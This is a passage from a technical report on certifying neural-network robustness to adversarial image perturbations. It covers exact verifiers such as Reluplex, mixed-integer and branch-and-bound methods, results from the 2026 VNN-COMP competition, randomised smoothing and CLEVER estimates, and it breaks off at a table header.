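Widening a seven-layer network helped throughout the range tested, from half to 16 times the standard width, but each increase helped less than the one before. On test images the effect was small. Doubling the width raised IBP-R's certified accuracy at 2/255 from 60.87% to 62.03% and lowered IBP's at 8/255 from 34.17% to 33.98%.

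Greater width may help only in certified training. Wu and colleagues reported in 2021 that wider networks are more accurate on unaltered images but less stable under perturbations, which could make them less robust to attack.

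## Finding the exact answer, and what it costs

Ranges and linear bounds often certify a smaller distance than the true one, because they allow combinations of outputs that the neurons can never produce together. An exact method closes this gap by splitting the problem into cases in which individual neurons are fixed as on or off. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is linear and the problem is easy to solve. The running time depends on how many combinations of states the program has to check before it can stop.

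### Why the problem is hard

Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input in a set defined by linear inequalities makes the network's outputs meet a given linear condition. If the condition is that another class scores at least as high as the chosen one, such an input is an adversarial example.

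A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check and every other problem with quickly checkable solutions can be translated into it. Here, checking a solution takes one run of the network. A fast method for verification would also solve all those other problems. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The translation starts from formulas in logic. A formula here is a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. The SAT ReLU benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe in their report on the 2026 verification competition, turns such formulas into networks with one hidden layer. One can build a network of this kind in four steps:

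1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
2. Each clause becomes a neuron. For "a or b or not c" the neuron computes max(0, c − a − b), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
3. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
4. Two more neurons per variable compute max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these values, so it is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1.

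An input that gives a first output of 1 and a second output of 0 exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

The problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer. Additional layers add unstable neurons and loosen the bounds that a program uses to rule out combinations, so the program has more combinations to check.

Closely approximating the distance is also hard, as Weng and colleagues proved for the minimum ℓ1 distortion.

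Both results concern the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier. The SAT ReLU formulas have up to 100 variables, yet four programs in the 2026 competition solved all 100 formulas.

### Reluplex

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' program, extends the simplex algorithm, which solves systems of linear inequalities by adjusting variables until each lies in its permitted range. Since a ReLU is not linear, Reluplex gives each neuron one variable for its input and another for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which presents a framework for convolutional networks, Reluplex repairs these violations as it runs and often finishes without splitting a neuron into separate on and off cases.

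The two-neuron network at (1, 0) shows how this can happen. At radius 0.8, an adversarial example needs two outputs that sum to at most 0.5. If every variable starts at zero, simplex raises x1 to 0.2, the smallest permitted value, and both neurons then receive 0.2. Their outputs are still zero, which breaks the ReLU rule, so Reluplex sets both outputs to 0.2. They sum to 0.4 and every condition holds, so Reluplex returns (0.2, 0) as an adversarial example.

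If repairs to a neuron keep undoing each other, Reluplex splits the search into two cases. In one, the neuron must output its input, and in the other it must output zero. The search is guaranteed to end because after enough splits only linear inequalities remain.

Katz and colleagues tested the program on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs and 300 neurons in six layers. According to *Reluplex*, these networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier techniques could analyse. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

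### Mixed-integer programming

Tjeng and colleagues (2019) wrote the problem as a mixed-integer programme, which is a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable neuron that receives y between l and u and outputs z, the programme has a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ y − l(1 − a).

The constraints force z to equal y when a = 1, so the neuron is on, and force z to be zero when a = 0. Tight ranges make the programme smaller because more neurons can be proved stable, meaning always on or always off, and stable neurons need no switch.

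A solver typically starts by letting each switch take any value between 0 and 1, so that the inequalities describe the triangle relaxation. In the two-neuron network at (−1, 0), with radius 0.7, each neuron receives a value between −2.4 and 0.4. At the point (−0.3, 0), the relaxed programme allows both switches to be 0.75 and each neuron to output 0.3. The total of 0.6 is more than the 0.5 needed to flip the answer, although both neurons actually output zero at that point. The solver therefore picks a switch and solves the programme once with it at 0 and once with it at 1. It then repeats this with another switch in each case where the relaxation still allows an adversarial example.

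The solver can also add a cutting plane, an inequality that every true solution satisfies but the relaxed solution violates. The two neurons are never both on in this region, so their switches satisfy a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1. Each neuron's output is at most 0.4 times its switch, so the two outputs add up to at most 0.4. This proves, without any split, that the answer stays B.

A mixed-integer programme can also compute the distance directly by minimising the size of the change, subject to the constraint that the answer flips. A completed run returns the minimum distortion.

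### Branch and bound on linear bounds

Solving a linear programme for every branch takes too long on large networks. α,β-CROWN instead uses linear bounds, which a graphics processor can compute for many branches at once.

At (−1, 0) and radius 0.7, the linear bounds allow the two outputs to sum to 0.6. The margin of B over A is 0.5 minus this sum, so its lower bound is −0.1 and the proof fails. The program can then split the neuron that receives x1 + x2:

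- If the neuron is off, it outputs zero. The other neuron outputs at most 0.4, so the margin is at least 0.1.
- If the neuron is on, x1 + x2 is at least zero. Since x1 is at most −0.3, x2 must be at least 0.3. The other neuron then receives at most −0.6 and is off. The neuron that is on outputs at most 0.4, so the margin is again at least 0.1.

Both branches pass, so there is no adversarial example within 0.7. The same split works at every radius below 0.75, the exact distance, whereas the triangle relaxation worked only up to 2/3.

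The second branch used the condition x1 + x2 ≥ 0 to narrow the other neuron's range. Ordinary linear bounds ignore such conditions, and the β in the program's name refers to a way of including them. Suppose the branch requires s(x) ≥ 0, and the program already has the bound g(x) ≥ a·x + d. Then for any β ≥ 0, every input in the branch satisfies

g(x) ≥ a·x + d − β·s(x).

The extra term lowers the bound inside the branch and raises it outside. If the lowest point of the old bound lies outside the branch, a suitable β raises the bound's minimum over the whole square. The program searches for β by gradient ascent, as it does for the slopes of the lines.

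In this example, β alone would not have been enough, because the lowest point of the loose bound lies inside the branch. The program also has to narrow the other neuron's range. In 2025 the developers added Clip-and-Verify, which narrows ranges in this way. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, repeat the developers' statement that it can more than halve the time needed to verify the stability of control systems.

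Other programs split the problem in different ways. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, divides the input region for small problems and splits neurons for larger ReLU networks. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs gives 32 boxes, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image gives 2^3072. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, uses a technique from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of neuron states is impossible, it records the conflict and avoids every later combination that contains it.

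### From yes or no to a distance

To turn a verifier's yes-or-no answers into a distance, a user can search by halving. Suppose an attack on the two-neuron network at (−1, 0) has found an adversarial example at distance 0.9. The user queries the midpoint between 0 and 0.9 and continues from there:

| Radius queried | Verifier's answer | Distance now known to lie between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.450 | no adversarial example | 0.450 and 0.900 |
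| 0.675 | no adversarial example | 0.675 and 0.900 |
| 0.788 | adversarial example found | 0.675 and 0.788 |
| 0.731 | no adversarial example | 0.731 and 0.788 |
| 0.759 | adversarial example found | 0.731 and 0.759 |

Ten queries would narrow the interval to less than 0.001. An adversarial example found by a query often lies closer than the radius queried, and its distance is then a better upper limit.

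A timeout is not evidence for either answer, so if the query at 0.731 had timed out, the distance would still lie between 0.675 and 0.788. The user could try other radii, but queries near the true distance tend to be the hardest. Just below it, the smallest margin is close to zero, so even slightly loose bounds prevent a proof. Just above it, adversarial examples may occupy only a tiny part of the region. An exact method with a time limit therefore often returns an interval, as does an attack combined with an ordinary lower bound, though the exact method's interval is usually narrower.

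Timeouts leave a similar gap on a test set. If the verifier times out on 10% of the images, robust accuracy could be up to 10 percentage points higher than certified accuracy.

### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared these programs every year since 2020. In 2026, thirteen tools competed on 3,618 queries. Each query consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. Many of the properties concern robustness, and others concern how controllers or database systems behave.

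Each team chooses from three cloud machines of equal cost. The people who propose a set of queries also choose its time limits, which should total no more than six hours under the rules. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample (an input that violates the property), loses 150 points for an incorrect result, and gets nothing for an undecided query. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each set scores 100.

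The main track had 24 sets with 3,373 queries. The table gives results for the top five tools and two others for comparison.

| Place | Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted | Incorrect result or missing counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
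| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the queries. It had also won in 2025, when Kaulen and colleagues ranked NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. Vibecheck is new. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, and it combines mixed-integer programming with branch and bound on a graphics processor.

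Reluplex ran for days on the ACAS Xu networks. Three tools have since solved all 186 queries on them, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. The largest network with a full set of proofs for images is VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. The next table shows the share of queries that the four leading tools solved on these and other deep networks.

| Networks | Layers | Time limit per query | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
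|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 6 | 116 s | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Small image classifiers | 7 | 30 s on average | 84.4% | 84.4% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| VGG-16 | 16 | 20 min on average | 100% | 88.9% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 19 | 100 s | 88.5% | 89.0% | 68.0% | 55.0% |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 19 and 21 | 100 s | 80.0% | 79.0% | 68.5% | 59.5% |

The remaining queries were undecided because the tool ran out of time, crashed or otherwise stopped without an answer. On the CIFAR-100 networks, for example, α,β-CROWN left 20% undecided and PyRAT 40.5%.

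The solved share does not fall steadily with depth, partly because the sets differ in difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 queries, which range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. A change to one pixel reaches only a small part of the early layers and leaves most neurons there stable, so such a query is much easier than one would expect from the network's size. The benchmark's description gives no radius for the changes to the whole image, so the proofs do not show how large a change VGG-16 can withstand.

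The CIFAR-100 set excludes every query that plain CROWN could prove, so the shares of queries solved understate how often the tools would succeed on randomly chosen images. But the networks' developers trained them using CROWN's bounds, which should make them easier to verify than ordinary networks of the same depth.

Splitting is essential for some networks but adds almost nothing for others, as results from SuperSimple suggest. SuperSimple runs a PGD attack and then computes linear bounds with optimised slopes, but does no splitting. It proved no queries on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 139 respectively. On a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 queries and α,β-CROWN proved 121.

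### Why a proof can be wrong

A complete verifier is always right in theory, but its code may contain errors. A counterexample is easy to check. When the verifier reports a proof, however, it usually provides no evidence that it examined every branch, and checking that would mean repeating much of the work.

The competition recorded 1,135 incorrect results or missing counterexamples in its main track, which is not the same as 1,135 false proofs. Agate, an early prototype, accounts for 955 of them, and its developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out. NeuralSAT received 94 penalties, 86 of them on one set of sentence classifiers.

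False proofs can also go uncounted. When tools disagree, the organisers side with the one that reports a counterexample, if it is valid. If no tool finds one, a false proof earns full points. On two small vision transformers, ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may have better bounds for these networks, but the set's designers had removed most queries with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT received ten penalties on other sets.

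Some results that the competition counts as proofs are what this report calls estimates. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound".

Researchers build queries with known answers to catch false proofs. Half of the SAT ReLU formulas have a solution by construction, so a verifier that reports a proof for one of them must be wrong. SoundnessBench contains adversarial examples that standard attacks struggle to find. α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 45 of the benchmark's 60 queries, Vibecheck for 39 and PyRAT for 7. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on this benchmark, all on queries for which α,β-CROWN had found a valid counterexample.

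Rounding is a separate source of error. Verifiers usually treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round to a limited number of digits, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the sum is rounded back to 100 million, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. A verifier may therefore prove a property that holds in exact arithmetic but fails when the network runs on a computer. Rounding in the verifier's own calculations can also introduce errors into the proof. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

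Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that missed the conditions by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. For instance, the two-neuron network has no adversarial example within a radius of 0.74999 around (1, 0). But the margin at (0.25001, 0) is only 0.00002, so that point would pass as a counterexample under a tolerance of 0.0001, even though another tool could correctly prove that none exists.

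In 2026 the organisers made the check stricter. The input of a counterexample must now lie exactly within the permitted region, and the organisers run the network on it with fixed software versions. If the output violates the property with no tolerance applied, the counterexample is valid and can count against a tool that reported a proof. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that submitted it still gets full points, but the counterexample doesn't count against other tools. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome of very close cases still depends on how the chosen software rounds.

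In the longer term, they aim to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. For the split at (−1, 0), such a proof would contain the two branches and the inequalities showing that the margin stays positive in each. The checker would redo the arithmetic and confirm that the branches cover every permitted input, but it would not have to search for the split.

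## Certifying a noise-averaged version of the network

Randomised smoothing avoids the layer-by-layer analysis of the earlier proofs by certifying a different classifier. This classifier adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy, and returns the majority answer. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it as a provable defence and used it to build the first certified classifier for ImageNet. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the best possible certified radius for this method.

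The noise is Gaussian: each input value receives an independent random amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The original network is the base classifier, and the majority vote is the smoothed classifier. Suppose the base classifier answers A on a share of at least p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. The smoothed classifier then answers A for every change whose ℓ2 size is below

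R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

### Why the radius holds

An attacker who moves the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The vote is still A if the network answers A on more than half of the moved cloud. The only known fact about the network is that it answers A on a share p of the original cloud, so the proof has to assume the worst network consistent with that fact.

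The worst network puts its wrong answers where the move helps the attacker most. Some points become more likely after the move and others less likely, and the ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst network therefore answers A up to a flat boundary at right angles to δ and B everywhere beyond it. To leave a share p on the A side, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from the input. After the move, the share answering A is

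Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

which stays above one half exactly while ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example above, a move of 0.5 leaves A with at least 91% of the votes, a move of 1 with at least 63%, and a move of 1.16 with 50%.

No larger radius can be certified from p alone, because some network with the same p has a noise-averaged version whose prediction changes just beyond this radius. For a two-class linear classifier, the formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary.

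The result is also a Lipschitz bound. As Cohen and colleagues note, later work showed that, for any network, Φ⁻¹ of the share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. Φ⁻¹(p) takes the place of the margin, and the user sets the Lipschitz constant by choosing σ.

### From samples to a certificate

Nobody can compute the true share for a deep network, so the procedure estimates it:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and take the most common answer as the candidate.
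2. Run it on 100,000 fresh copies and count how often the candidate appears.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit on the true share, which is wrong with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If the limit exceeds one half, return σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the limit is about 0.989, and at σ = 0.5 the radius drops from 1.163 to about 1.145.

Sampling also limits the certified radius. A network whose true share is p gives n matching answers with probability pⁿ, so n matching answers cannot rule out a share as low as α^(1/n). With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, that share is 0.99993, and the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ even if the network gives the same answer everywhere. The limit is 3.2σ with 10,000 samples, and using a million raises it only to 4.3σ.

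With more than two classes, the procedure treats all rivals as one class. A sharper formula uses the runner-up's share q and gives a radius of σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this radius is never smaller than the two-class one and can be positive when p is below one half. If A has 45% of the votes and no rival has more than 20%, the sharper formula gives a radius of 0.36σ, while the two-class formula cannot certify any radius.

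### Why depth drops out

The proof doesn't refer to layers, weights or activation functions, and the procedure only queries the network. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) observes, the certificate depends on the classifier only through p, so two networks with the same p get the same radius regardless of their depth.

Depth still affects the time per query and how well the network classifies noisy images. In 2019, when exact verifiers had handled at most about 100,000 neurons, Cohen and colleagues certified a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 in 15 seconds per image and a 50-layer network on ImageNet in 110 seconds per image.

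### What the certificate costs

The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, and the original network may be more or less robust. For the two-neuron network at (1, 0), with σ = 0.5, about 95.9% of noisy copies are classified as A, which gives a certified radius of 0.87. The original network ties at (0.25, 0), which is 0.75 away, but 63% of noisy copies of that point are still classified as A.

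The guarantee therefore applies in use only if the deployed system classifies by the vote. This takes fewer samples than certification. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues classified an ImageNet image in 0.15 seconds and reached 65% accuracy, but the system abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, the abstention rate fell to 1%. An attacker can also force abstentions by moving an input to where the vote is nearly tied, even inside the certified radius.

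Each certificate may be false with probability up to α. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a deterministic alternative based on Lipschitz constants, argues that even a rate below 0.1% is unacceptable where security requires an absolute guarantee. It also argues that lowering the rate takes many more samples. No number of samples can bring the error probability to zero, which supports the first objection. The second is weaker, because the ceiling depends on ln(α)/n, so cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many samples to keep the same ceiling.

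The noise level forces a further trade-off. At (−1, 0) the two-neuron network answers B, and its exact ℓ2 distance is 1.06. The smoothed version behaves as follows:

| σ | Share answering B | Radius from the exact share | Ceiling with 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.999% | 1.05 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 99.998% | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 96.5% | 0.91 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 72.8% | 0.61 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 49.1% | none, the vote goes to A | 7.6 |

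With little noise, the sampling ceiling limits the radius. As the noise grows, many copies leave the roughly right-angled wedge where the network answers B, and eventually the averaged network's answer changes. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes the same rise and fall of the radius in general, and finds that for a bounded region the highest achievable radius shrinks as the dimension grows.

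*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) tested one classifier on ImageNet at two noise levels. At σ = 0.5, it certified 64.4% of images at radius 0.5 and 34.8% at radius 1.5, but none at radius 2, because the largest radius it could certify with 10,000 samples was 1.6. At σ = 1, it certified 24.0% at radius 2, but only 47.8% at radius 0.5.

They fix this by choosing σ separately for each input. A second smoothed network sets σ, and its certificate guarantees that σ stays the same for nearby inputs. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two error probabilities are added together. This takes about 60% more time than ordinary smoothing.

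### Removing the noise first

An ordinary network classifies noisy images badly because it wasn't trained on any, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) instead put a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise, in front of an existing classifier. The proof still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as one base classifier. The certificate doesn't depend on any attack having failed, unlike the accuracy claimed for PixelDefend, which also cleaned up images before classifying them.

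The system picks the diffusion step whose noise level matches σ, predicts the noise in a single pass, and subtracts it. Running all the steps would take longer and let errors accumulate. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) show in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that the image left after one pass is the original plus σ times the error in the predicted noise. They therefore search for noise that makes the classifier fail after denoising, and fine-tune the classifier on the resulting images.

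In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) train a single network, first to produce similar internal representations of an image at neighbouring noise levels, and then to predict class labels.

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at four ℓ2 radii. A radius of 1 allows one pixel value to change by its full range, or 1,000 pixel values by about 8 grey levels each.

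| System | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | not given |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025, σ chosen per input | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% | not given |

The second and third rows come from Hedayatnia and colleagues, who tested only 100 images, so a figure of 64% has a margin of error of about nine points. Cohen and Lei each used 500 images. The first four rows also combine several noise levels, so none of them describes a single classifier. In the third row, for example, the first two figures come from a system that is 79% accurate on unaltered images, and the last two from one that is 68% accurate. The last row uses one system at every radius, which partly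 explains its lower figures.

Certification times vary widely. On one graphics processor, Lei and colleagues' smaller network took 6 seconds per image for 10,000 samples, compared with almost 4 minutes for the one-pass diffusion denoiser. DensePure, which denoises in several steps and takes several votes per sample, took 52 minutes. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that increasing the votes per sample from one to five raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

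*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The method tracks the noise through a linear approximation of the network near the input, so unlike standard smoothing, it doesn't treat the network purely as a black box.

### ℓ∞ changes in high dimension

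A change of ε in each of d input values has an ℓ2 size of ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore gives an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d, as *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, √d is 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 protects against changes of up to about two thirds of a grey level in each value. Certifying the ℓ∞ radius that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, 4/255, would require an ℓ2 radius of 6.1.

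On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Sun and colleagues' fine-tuned system certifies 8.83% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75. Small networks trained with interval bounds certify about 31% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, but they were built for ℓ∞ changes, unlike the smoothed system.

Other kinds of noise don't remove the factor. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proved that for a broad class of distributions with independent noise in each value, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) showed that any noise distribution that certifies a fixed ℓ∞ radius for all base classifiers must have a standard deviation that grows with √d in 99% of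 the pixels, so the noise eventually overwhelms the image as d increases.

These limits arise because the method ignores the network's internal structure, which is also why depth is irrelevant to it. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) states its own limit for methods that use only the share p. A method that gets more information from the base classifier can certify more, but the one the paper cites was 100 times slower.

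The effect of dimension is less clear for ℓ2 changes. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound on the ℓ2 radius with a factor of 5/√d and concludes that the radius shrinks as d grows. But the bound's other factor is the typical length of the noise, about σ√d for Gaussian noise, so the bound is about 5σ in any high dimension. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can even help, because they stay recognisable under more noise and allow a larger σ.

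### Ranking networks by their smoothed radii

Smoothed radii can rank complete smoothed systems, but they are a poor guide to the robustness of the networks inside them, because they depend on p, which measures accuracy under noise at the chosen σ. Suppose a network misclassifies a tiny region right beside every image, and one noisy copy in a million lands there. The network's minimum distortion is close to zero, yet these regions hardly change p. Conversely, an ordinary network may withstand small changes but get no certificate because it fails under heavy noise.

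The rest of the system also affects certified accuracy. Three groups tested the one-pass diffusion denoiser on ImageNet with 10,000 samples, each using a different classifier that it had not fine-tuned. At radius 1, Lei and colleagues certified 41.4%, Sun and colleagues 52.4% and Hedayatnia and colleagues 54%. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported 53.0% at radius 1.5 for another system, but Lei and colleagues got at most 28.2% when they ran that system with their own base classifier.

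Averaging the radii over a test set makes comparisons worse. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) compares two classifiers, with σ = 1, on a test set split evenly between two classes. One always gives the same answer, so it is right on half the inputs and reaches the sampling ceiling on each of those. The other is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every input.

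| Samples per input | Average radius, constant answer | Average radius, 90% on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order changes twice, and beyond 200 samples the useless classifier stays ahead. Easy inputs raise the average disproportionately because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on one input adds as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another. On CIFAR-10, training methods with higher average radii did worse on hard inputs than plain training on noisy images.

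They recommend publishing the distribution of p over the test set instead. Readers can use it to calculate the certified accuracy at any radius for a given σ, and they can at least rank two networks by their accuracy under noise if both were tested on the same images at the same σ.

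## Estimating robustness by sampling: CLEVER and later scores

Randomised smoothing uses samples to certify robustness, but the certificate covers only the majority vote over noisy copies of the input. Other methods use samples to estimate the robustness of the original network. These methods run on large networks and most involve no attack, but there is no proof that their scores are correct.

### How CLEVER works

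CLEVER stands for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. Weng and colleagues based it on the lower bound from the local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest norm of the margin's gradient in a region around the input. Nobody can search the whole region, but software can compute the gradient at any single point, so CLEVER estimates the maximum from random points:

1. Pick a random point within distance R of the input, compute the gradient of the margin there, and record its norm.
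2. Do this for 1,024 points and keep only the largest norm.
3. Repeat for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its end point, a, as the Lipschitz constant.
5. Return the smaller of g(x₀)/a and R.

This gives the score for one rival class. The untargeted score is the smallest over all rival classes.

Using the largest of the 512,000 recorded norms would be simpler, but it is usually smaller than the true maximum, so dividing the margin by it would give too large a radius. The fitted curve corrects for this by estimating how far the norms extend beyond those in the sample.

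The choice of curve comes from extreme value theory. If the distribution of the largest value in a random sample settles into a stable shape as the sample grows, that shape belongs to one of three families. In two of them, the Gumbel and the Fréchet, there is no upper limit. The reverse Weibull has one, and a network's gradient norms have one too. Its formula is

G(y) = exp( −((a − y)/b)^c ) for y below a,

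where G(y) is the probability that a batch's maximum is at most y. The parameters b and c set the width and shape of the curve, and a is the largest value it allows.

In the two-neuron network with R = 1, every batch around (1, 0) or (−1, 0) has a maximum ℓ∞ gradient norm of 2, so no fitting is needed. CLEVER returns 0.75 and 0.25, the same radii we certified using the exact constant. Even when sampling finds the constant exactly, the score can be far below the minimum distortion, as it is at (−1, 0).

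Large ReLU networks have so many combinations of on and off neurons that their gradient norms behave almost like a continuous quantity. Weng and colleagues ran a standard goodness-of-fit test on the maxima for each image, and for every network at least 93% of images passed. The test compares the fitted curve only with the sampled maxima, so it can't detect a steep region that no sample reached.

Such a region may be close to the input. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, and an ImageNet image has 150,528 values. With R = 5, which all the experiments used, the chance that a uniformly random ℓ2 sample lands within 4.995 of the image is less than one in 10⁶⁵. The Carlini–Wagner attack found adversarial examples at average distances below 1, so CLEVER measured the slope of the margin almost entirely at points farther from the image than those examples. In ℓ∞,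 a radius of 5 is five times the full range of a pixel, and the published algorithm doesn't restrict the samples to valid images.

Sampling gradients works far better than an earlier method, which estimated the constant from the slope between pairs of random points. In high dimensions, the line between two random points rarely runs in the steepest direction. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network and the least likely target class, the earlier method estimated an average radius of 2.63, although the attack had succeeded at 0.84, while CLEVER estimated 0.16.

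On one graphics processor, a batch took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet, 5.0 for ResNet-50 and 8.9 for Inception-v3, all ImageNet classifiers. At that rate, 500 batches take 24 to 74 minutes per image and target class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave much the same score as 500, but the untargeted algorithm repeats the procedure for each of ImageNet's 999 rival classes. With 500 batches per class, one untargeted score for ResNet-50 would take about a month. Weng and colleagues computed untargeted scores only for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

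### CLEVER on eleven networks

Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with attack distances on four MNIST networks, four CIFAR-10 networks and the three ImageNet classifiers. For each image they targeted the least likely class, a random class and the runner-up. The attacks succeeded on every image, so any CLEVER score higher than the attack distance must be an overestimate of that image's robustness.

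On Inception-v3, the score exceeded the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 distance for 25% of images with the least likely target, 23% with a random target and 15% with the runner-up. On ResNet-50 and MobileNet, it did so for at most 4% of images. These percentages are minimum error rates, since the true distance may be smaller than the attack distance. Weng and colleagues point out that when the score was too high on Inception-v3, it was fairly close to the attack distance. In ℓ∞, the score never exceeded the attack distance on the ImageNet networks, but it was several times smaller, so it could be further off without exceeding that distance.

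Some smaller networks had larger errors. On a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the average attack distance fell from 1.123 to 0.262 when the target changed from the least likely class to the runner-up. The average CLEVER score only fell from 0.620 to 0.599, leaving it at more than twice the attack distance for the runner-up. On an MNIST network with bounded ReLUs, whose outputs cannot exceed a fixed limit, the average score was higher than the average attack distance for all three targets. That network also had the lowest share of images passing the goodness-of-fit test. But every image passed on the CIFAR-10 network, so passing the test does not guarantee a good estimate.

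The next table gives the average ℓ2 distances for the ImageNet networks.

| Network | Least likely, attack | Least likely, CLEVER | Random, attack | Random, CLEVER | Runner-up, attack | Runner-up, CLEVER |
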